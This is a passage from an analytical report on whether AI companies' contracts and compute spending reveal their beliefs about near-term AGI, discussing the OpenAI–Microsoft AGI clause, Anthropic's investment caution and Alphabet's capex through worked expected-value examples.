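In 2019, Microsoft accepted a license that excluded AGI, the most valuable thing OpenAI hoped to make. A company that thought AGI was remote might well accept those terms, but so might one that wanted early access to useful technology and had no better offer. When Microsoft renegotiated in 2025, it insisted on keeping access to later models. It may have come to take AGI more seriously, but OpenAI also needed its consent to reorganize, so Microsoft could have demanded that access without expecting to need it.

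Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI will have revenue of 100 in each year from 2027 to 2030. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC source who put Microsoft's share at 20%, so OpenAI would pay 80 in total under the April agreement. If the old clause ended the payments when the panel verified AGI at the end of 2028, OpenAI would save 40. The clause is therefore worth 20 to OpenAI if OpenAI sees a 50% chance of verification at that date, and 2 if it sees a 5% chance.

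Now suppose OpenAI can exchange the clause for a cap of 70, which saves it 10 for certain. It should accept only if it puts the chance of verified AGI by the end of 2028 at 25% or less. Microsoft would give up 10 to avoid a possible loss of 40, so it should accept only if it puts the chance at 25% or more. Taken alone, the exchange would make sense for both only if Microsoft thought verified AGI by then was at least as likely as OpenAI did.

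That seems unlikely, and other terms of the agreement explain it better. OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Directions on Microsoft notes that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, that OpenAI had planned to buy a large amount of Amazon's chip capacity, and that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute the arrangement. OpenAI may simply have valued the freedom to work with Amazon more than a clause that might never benefit it. The announcements don't give the size of the cap, so an outsider can't calculate what OpenAI received for the clause.

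A confident company could also have expected little from the clause, because OpenAI would first have had to persuade the panel. If OpenAI saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance that the panel would then agree in time, the probability of a payout was 20% and the clause was worth 8. It would have been sensible to exchange it for a certain 10. Microsoft also had less to lose from the clause than the payments suggest, because it is a major shareholder in OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* predicts that Microsoft will profit mainly through those shares. If Microsoft owned a quarter of OpenAI, it would benefit from a quarter of whatever OpenAI saved.

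So the end of the clause is poor evidence that OpenAI had lost faith in near-term AGI. But a firm would have been foolish to give up the clause if it was nearly certain of AGI by 2028, expected the panel to agree quickly and gained little from the other terms, so at least one of these was not true of OpenAI.

Five months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people would one day see its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the early stages of AGI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*, which reports the remark, uses AGI to mean software that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have saved OpenAI money at Microsoft's expense. Because OpenAI would have had this financial reason to declare AGI, a formal declaration would not have made the claim more credible. Only the panel's agreement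 would have been good evidence. By September 2026, Brockman's remark had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### Trading the years after 2030 for computing power

A contract designed to reveal beliefs could do better. Imagine a firm that wants more computing power before the end of 2030 and offers to pay for it with most of its value after that date. The terms and figures below are invented, in billions of dollars at present value:

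- Without the bargain, the firm is worth 600 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and 200 if it doesn't.
- A supplier provides computing that costs it 100. This makes the firm worth 1,000 if AGI arrives in time. Otherwise, it earns the firm 40 from ordinary customers before the date.
- If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the supplier takes 80% of the business. If an independent panel finds that it has arrived, the supplier gets nothing.

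If AGI comes late, the firm keeps a fifth of its 200 and the 40 it earned from customers, for a total of 80.

| | AGI by end of 2030 | No AGI by then | Expected value at 5% | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm refuses | 600 | 200 | 220 | 400 |
| Firm signs | 1,000 | 80 | 126 | 540 |
| Difference | +400 | −120 | −94 | +140 |

A firm that expects late AGI would refuse this investment, while one that expects near-term AGI would accept it. The investment breaks even if the probability of near-term AGI is 120/520, or about 23%. The skeptical firm would invest only if an audience rewarded it with at least 94 for doing so.

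The bargain also distinguishes firms that expect AGI early from those that expect it later. A firm that gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance but is otherwise sure it will arrive in 2035 has even more to lose by signing than an ordinary skeptic, because it would be handing over most of a company that was about to succeed. With AGI five years late, the firm would still be worth about 298, which is 600 discounted at 15% a year. The supplier would take 239 of that, so the firm's expected loss from signing would be 169, compared with 94 for the ordinary skeptic.

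The supplier takes the other side of the bet. It spends 100 to receive 160 if AGI comes late, so it needs to think the chance of AGI by 2030 is at most 37.5%. A believer and a skeptic can both expect to profit from this contract, and an observer who sees them sign it learns something about what each believes.

#### Why the firm must keep its value if AGI arrives

A simpler contract would give the supplier 80% of the firm after 2030 whatever happened. This would deter believers more than skeptics. If AGI came early, the firm would keep 200 of its 1,000, but it could have had 600 without signing. The skeptic would expect to lose 134 and the believer 260, so neither would sign.

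The believer would accept the simpler contract only if it expected to collect at least 65% of AGI's value before the end of 2030. A firm that expected AGI in 2027 might hope for that, but one that expected it in 2029 would have little time to earn the money. Canceling the transfer if AGI arrives solves this problem but makes the panel essential. It also requires the two sides to agree in advance on a definition of AGI, which OpenAI and Microsoft found hard even with less at stake.

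The firm might also find ways to avoid the loss. If its managers saw in 2030 that AGI was not coming, they could leave with their best researchers and start another company. If they could take half of the 200 with them, the insiders' loss from signing would fall from 120 to 40, and their threshold would fall to 9%. A supplier would want long employment contracts or a claim on whatever the founders did next.

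Anthropic's financing from Broadcom faintly resembles this bargain, since Broadcom may turn its notes into Anthropic shares at a discount if revenue falls short of expectations. But revenue can grow without AGI, and Anthropic would give up only a small part of the company.

#### Two ways to pay for the same computing

A very large prize would spoil the bargain as it spoils other signals. If the extra computing were worth 4,000 with early AGI instead of 400, the skeptic would expect to gain 86 and would sign. Raising the pledge from 80% of the business to all of it, the most a firm can pledge, would not deter the skeptic, which would still expect to gain 48.

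The supplier could get around this by offering a choice. The firm may have the computing for 100 in cash, or in exchange for the conditional 80% of its business. It receives the same computing in both cases, so the value of early AGI no longer affects the decision. All that matters is which payment is cheaper:

| Conviction | Cost of paying cash | Expected cost of the pledge | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
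| 5% | 100 | 152 | cash |
| 37.5% | 100 | 100 | neither |
| 50% | 100 | 80 | pledge |

A skeptic attracted by the potential payoff would still want the computing power, but would pay cash instead of making the pledge. The choice is evidence of a firm's beliefs only if the firm has the cash or can borrow it on fair terms, since a skeptic without money might have to make the pledge. Hyperscalers are more likely than most startups to have that choice. A firm might also pay cash because it dislikes risk, so choosing cash is weaker evidence of skepticism than choosing the pledge is of belief.

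### The three cases compared

The scores below are this report's own judgments and do not come from its sources. The entries for SSI depend on its founders' motives, which outsiders can only guess. The column for the OpenAI–Microsoft clause treats OpenAI as the sender and uses the terms in force from October 2025 until April 2026. The last column assumes that the firm has a real choice between cash and the pledge.

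| Condition | SSI's refusal to sell products | OpenAI's AGI clause | Pledge of value after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns little if AGI is late | Partly: the team has a resale value | Yes: the clause pays nothing | Yes: the supplier takes most of the firm |
| Depends on a date | No: Sutskever's forecast runs to 2045 | Partly: the revenue share had a limited life, but a panel controlled the timing | Yes: the end of 2030 |
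| Decision-maker bears the loss | Partly: investors supply the money, while founders forgo other income | Mostly: OpenAI gives up other terms to keep the clause | Mostly: unless insiders can leave with part of the value |
| Audiences do not repay the cost | No: investors fund the company without a product | Partly: keeping the clause could impress supporters of OpenAI's mission | Probably: the reward would have to be very large |
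| A believer would accept | Yes, though many prefer revenue | Yes, if the panel is likely to agree | Yes, if AGI cancels the transfer |
| Value as evidence of a short timeline | Weak | Weak to moderate | Strong, if any firm chose it |

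## What restraint shows

If spending can be evidence that a firm expects AGI soon, restraint can be evidence that it doesn't. Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Anthropic's chief executive in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel recalled that Anthropic had predicted AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Yet Amodei had recently stressed how responsibly his company bought computing power compared with its rivals. Patel thought a firm that believed its own prediction would want the biggest data center it could get, because such an AI's work would be worth trillions of dollars. Caution seemed rational to him only for someone with a longer timeline.

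Anthropic was planning to build less than some other companies. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared the $50 billion that Anthropic had promised for American data centers with the $200 billion that Amazon planned to spend in 2026 alone. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026) put Anthropic's reported plans at 10 gigawatts or more over several years. OpenAI had announced deals for over 30 gigawatts in 2025, though announcing a deal takes little commitment.

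### Amodei's answer

Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90% or more. He also had a hunch, which he put at roughly 50/50, that it would take one to two years, or perhaps three. A "country of geniuses" is a higher bar than AGI, which doesn't have to match Nobel Prize winners.

He was less sure when the money would follow. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two to arrive, or even five, though he doubted it would be that long. Large companies put new software through legal and security reviews and then have to teach thousands of employees to use it. A drug that an AI invents still needs trials, factories and regulatory approval.

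Anthropic has to reserve data centers a year or two before it can use them. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing power a year for five years to match. The table shows what would happen if it placed that order and growth fell short.

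| Revenue growth | Annual rate, end of 2026, $ billion | Annual rate, end of 2027, $ billion | Shortfall against the yearly bill, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Fivefold each year | 50 | 250 | 750 |
| Tenfold, but a year late | 10 | 100 | 900 |

Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt Anthropic. That may be too pessimistic, since a firm growing that fast could probably raise money or rent out some of its capacity. But no lender would cover a gap of $750 billion a year, and if rivals had also bought too much capacity, few companies would want to rent Anthropic's. So Anthropic bought enough capacity for "hundreds of billions, not trillions" in revenue, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

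### When revenue comes after AGI

In the base case, a data center that costs 100 returns 400 if AGI arrives early, two years after the firm builds, and starts bringing in revenue at once. The servers then have four years left. They earn 20 from ordinary customers over their lives, plus 95 for each year of AGI revenue, so each year that revenue is delayed costs the firm 95. The table leaves out discounting, which would make delays even more costly.

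| Years from AGI to its revenue | Early payoff E | Threshold p* | Believer's (50%) expected profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 21% | +110 |
| 1 | 305 | 28% | +62.5 |
| 2 | 210 | 42% | +15 |
| almost 3 | 120 | 80% | −30 |
| 4 | 20 | none | −80 |

When the delay cuts E to 120, the threshold is (100 − 20)/(120 − 20), or 80%. The believer expects only 70 back on an investment of 100, so it doesn't build. The skeptic, at 5%, expects 25 and doesn't build either. An observer therefore can't tell them apart, although the believer still thinks early AGI is ten times as likely as the skeptic does.

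Refusing to invest puts an upper bound on a firm's conviction, just as investing puts a lower bound on it. The bound depends on the payoffs. An observer who knew that E was 120 would conclude only that the firm's conviction was below 80%. An observer who assumed that AGI would pay off at once would conclude that it was below 21%, and would mistake the believer for a skeptic.

### Why believers may fear bankruptcy more

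A late payoff makes a data center a worse investment. Bankruptcy adds a separate cost, because a firm that fails also loses whatever the rest of its business would have been worth. If V is that value and the firm loses it whenever AGI misses the date, the threshold with no audience benefit becomes

p* = (C − L + V) / (E − L + V)

V depends on what the firm expects to happen after the date. Take two firms that both see a 50% chance of AGI by the date, with E back at 400. One thinks that if AGI doesn't arrive by then, it won't for decades, and the firm would be worth only 50. Its threshold is 130/430, or 30%, so it builds. The other is sure that AGI would then arrive a year later, when a surviving firm would be worth 600. Its threshold is 680/980, or 69%, so it refuses.

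The firm with more faith in AGI is the one that declines the bet, because it wants to be in business when AGI arrives. Amodei reasoned this way when he asked what would happen if the "country of geniuses" came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and answered that Anthropic would go bankrupt. Limited liability gives a firm with little to lose the opposite incentive, so a desperate firm that doubts AGI is near might place an order that a prosperous firm would turn down despite believing in it.

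### The case that restraint shows doubt

Patel wasn't persuaded. Earlier in the interview he had called slow adoption an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy one that has already worked well. Companies hire people all the time despite the trouble, and pay them about $50 trillion a year in total.

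He made a similar point about the geniuses. If established companies were slow to employ them, they could start their own companies, or the lab could put them to work on AI research. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a real country of geniuses. On this view, someone who expects a long wait for revenue is expecting an AI that falls short of AGI.

The objection is strongest for work that people do entirely on computers, because an AI that could do nearly all of it could also handle much of the legal review and staff training that Amodei blamed for delays. It is weaker for medicine, where even a perfect drug has to be tested on patients. A lab that expected its first trillion dollars to come from software would have trouble defending a three-year delay, but a lab that expected it to come from cures would not.

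Amodei also asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on computing would achieve much more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain but thought it wasn't worth the risk of ruin. If the extra $700 billion adds little, a firm with almost any level of belief in near-term AGI could decline to spend it.

Patel was also puzzled that Anthropic had told investors it planned to become profitable in 2028, just when it might have its geniuses and a strong reason to reinvest. Amodei answered by describing a simplified lab that spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half of it serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half trains new models, so the lab earns $50 billion. But the lab has to buy the computing before it knows the demand. If customers used only $30 billion worth of computing, revenue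 would be $90 billion and the lab would lose $10 billion. He concluded that profit mostly means a lab has underestimated demand. But a lab can also choose to train more and serve less with the computing it already has. Amodei argued against shifting much more of it to training because each extra dollar of training buys less improvement, and because a lab without revenue can't raise money for the next round.

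Patel said that Amodei's position would also suit someone who thought AI was ten years from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei rejected this. In his slowest plausible case, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030. He said the industry was already building for such a future, and estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly triple that figure each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, that comes to $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. These industry totals don't explain why Anthropic's own share should be modest.

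### Telling caution from doubt

Amodei's explanation is weak evidence of what he believes, since a chief executive who privately doubted AGI could give the same one. An outsider has to look for choices that a cautious believer and a doubter would make differently.

One such choice is the earlier option, a bet too small to bankrupt the firm. It costs 5 and lets the firm buy the data center at 100 once it knows whether AGI is coming. When late revenue cuts E to 120, exercising the option gains only 20, so its threshold rises from 1.7% to 5/20, or 25%. The believer expects to make 5 and buys the option, while the skeptic expects to lose 4 and doesn't. A firm that professed a short timeline but refused both the data center and the option would appear to doubt that timeline. The test works only if a supplier is willing to hold capacity ready at that price, and a firm that expected rapid growth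 in ordinary sales would also want the option.

A lab that fears its forecast is a year off has good reason not to place a huge order for computing capacity for 2027. It has less reason to hold back on capacity for 2030, by which time Amodei expected trillions in revenue even if things went slowly. But orders need a lead time of only a year or two, so a lab that believes the forecast loses little by waiting until 2028 to order for 2030. The absence of those orders in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence of disbelief. If, at the end of 2028, a lab still forecast trillions by 2030 and could pay for the capacity but hadn't ordered it, that would be good evidence that it didn't believe the forecast.

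What leads a firm to invest more can also help explain its earlier restraint. If uncertain revenue was the obstacle, orders should grow when revenue does. If orders jumped after a promising research result while sales stayed flat, the earlier restraint would look more like doubt about the technology, because the worry about revenue would remain.

Anthropic's later commitments fit Amodei's explanation, which predicted that larger orders would follow revenue. The Decoder put the company's annualized revenue at $14 billion in early 2026. By the third quarter it was about $68 billion, already above the $50 billion that fivefold growth would have produced by the end of the year, and by November Anthropic had reported $900.9 billion of commitments. But a company that doubted AGI was near would also have ordered more with the same sales, so the larger orders are better evidence that revenue had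 limited Anthropic's earlier orders than that the company expects AGI soon.

### How much an absent investment can show

Suppose an investment is so demanding that only 10% of believers would make it, and no non-believers would. Seeing a firm make it proves that the firm is a believer. Seeing a firm decline proves very little, because 90% of believers decline too. Starting from even odds, the probability that the firm is a believer becomes

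0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 47%

The table compares this case with three others, again starting from 50%.

| Believers who would invest | Non-believers who would invest | Probability of belief if the firm invests | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 80% | 55% | 5% |

Investing can therefore be strong evidence of belief even when not investing is weak evidence of disbelief, and the reverse can also hold. In the last row, nearly everyone invests, as when ordinary customers will pay for a data center whether or not AGI is near. Building one is then weak evidence of belief, but a firm that refused would very probably be a non-believer. Amodei's trillion-dollar order belongs near the top of the table, since few believers in his position would have placed it.

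Repeated refusals, like investments by several firms, count as separate evidence only if they have separate causes. If a firm turned down ten investments, and a believer would have had an independent 10% chance of making each one, the probability that the firm was a believer would fall to 26%. If a shortage of cash explained all ten refusals, that probability would stay near 47%.

A firm can also only refuse a deal that someone has offered. Amodei pointed out that nobody could have sold Anthropic $10 trillion of computing power starting in mid-2027, because the industry couldn't produce it. Likewise, if a firm hasn't pledged its post-2030 value, that is no evidence of doubt unless a supplier has proposed such a pledge.

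Sometimes a firm declines an investment because it has a better one. *How would we know if market were "AGI" pilled?*, from MBI Deep Dives, an investor's newsletter, suggests that until recently Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was far from convinced of AGI, because he sold chips to as many companies as possible instead of building his own lab. But someone who believed in AGI could easily make the same choice, since selling chips pays well whichever lab succeeds, while a lab of Nvidia's own would compete with its customers and might lose.

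### Alphabet in 2023 and since

A well-known argument against early AGI uses the same kind of inference. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance at 0.4%. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less and is already deployed at scale, a much more demanding standard than AGI alone. Most of the essay multiplies the probabilities of ten necessary steps, but an appendix looks at what informed investors seem to believe.

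Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main example was Alphabet. In March 2023 it had $115 billion in cash and 191,000 employees, so it could easily have hired more AI researchers or moved more engineers into AI work, but it chose not to. They inferred that its managers didn't expect enough return from faster AGI research, and were therefore pessimistic about transformative AGI by 2043. They considered this stronger evidence than low interest rates or ordinary share prices, because Alphabet's managers know more about AI than the average trader.

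Alphabet could afford the investment, so the risk of bankruptcy doesn't explain its restraint. A distant date for AGI could. At the 15% return used earlier, 400 received in 2040 was worth only 37 in 2023. A company certain of AGI in 2040 would therefore have refused to pay 100 for it in 2023, and even one that expected AGI in 2033 would barely have broken even. Alphabet's restraint might have been evidence against AGI within ten years, but it had almost no bearing on whether AGI would arrive in the decade after that.

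Hiring is also a doubtful measure of belief. Alphabet might have thought that its researchers needed chips more than colleagues, or that a larger team would work less well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves credit much of AI's recent progress to the willingness to spend more on computing.

They reasoned the same way about self-driving cars. Alphabet had plenty of cash to fund its robotaxi company, Waymo, alone, so they took its decision to bring in outside investors as a sign of trouble. By October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). This expansion doesn't show whether robotaxis will ever be as cheap as human drivers, but Alphabet's reluctance to fund Waymo alone was a poor guide to whether the company would grow.

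Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* says that the company took steps to reduce its workforce in 2023 and 2024. Its capex, meanwhile, is set to rise from $32 billion in 2023 to about $200 billion in 2026. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that the company raised its 2026 capex forecast in July and kept the higher figure in October. An observer would infer growing skepticism about AGI from Alphabet's headcount alone, but growing belief from its capex alone.

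Neither conclusion is safe. The rise in capex weakens the essay's argument, because anyone who counts low spending as a sign of doubt has to count high spending as some sign of belief, unless something else explains it. But customer demand is an obvious other explanation. Alphabet (2025) cited growth across its business and demand from cloud customers when it raised its capex forecast for that year to between $91 billion and $93 billion.

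Alphabet's later commitments fit that explanation too. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's October filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The purchases include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers. The same filing lists $567.7 billion of revenue that customers have contracted to pay, more than half the size of the commitments. Suppose that 90% of companies that believed in near-term AGI would have expanded this much in Alphabet's position, and that 75% of companies that didn't believe in it would have done the same. The expansion would then raise the probability that Alphabet believes in near-term AGI from 50% to 55%.

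Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's valuation of about $4 billion in early 2023. They assumed transformative AGI would be worth $100 trillion a year and that Anthropic had a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of that value for ten years. That would make the company worth $10 trillion before discounting, more than a thousand times its valuation.

Discounting removes most of the gap. At a 15% discount rate, income beginning in 2043 would have been worth about $300 billion in 2023, and a price of $4 billion would imply a chance of AGI of a little over 1%. If Anthropic's chance of success and its share of the gains were each half as large, the implied chance of AGI would be about 5%. Early investors also had to expect later share sales to dilute their stakes. The low price may have reflected doubts about Anthropic as much as doubts about AGI.

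Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised over twenty times what the whole company had been worth in early 2023. But its revenue grew so much in between that investors could have paid far more for its shares without changing their minds about AGI.
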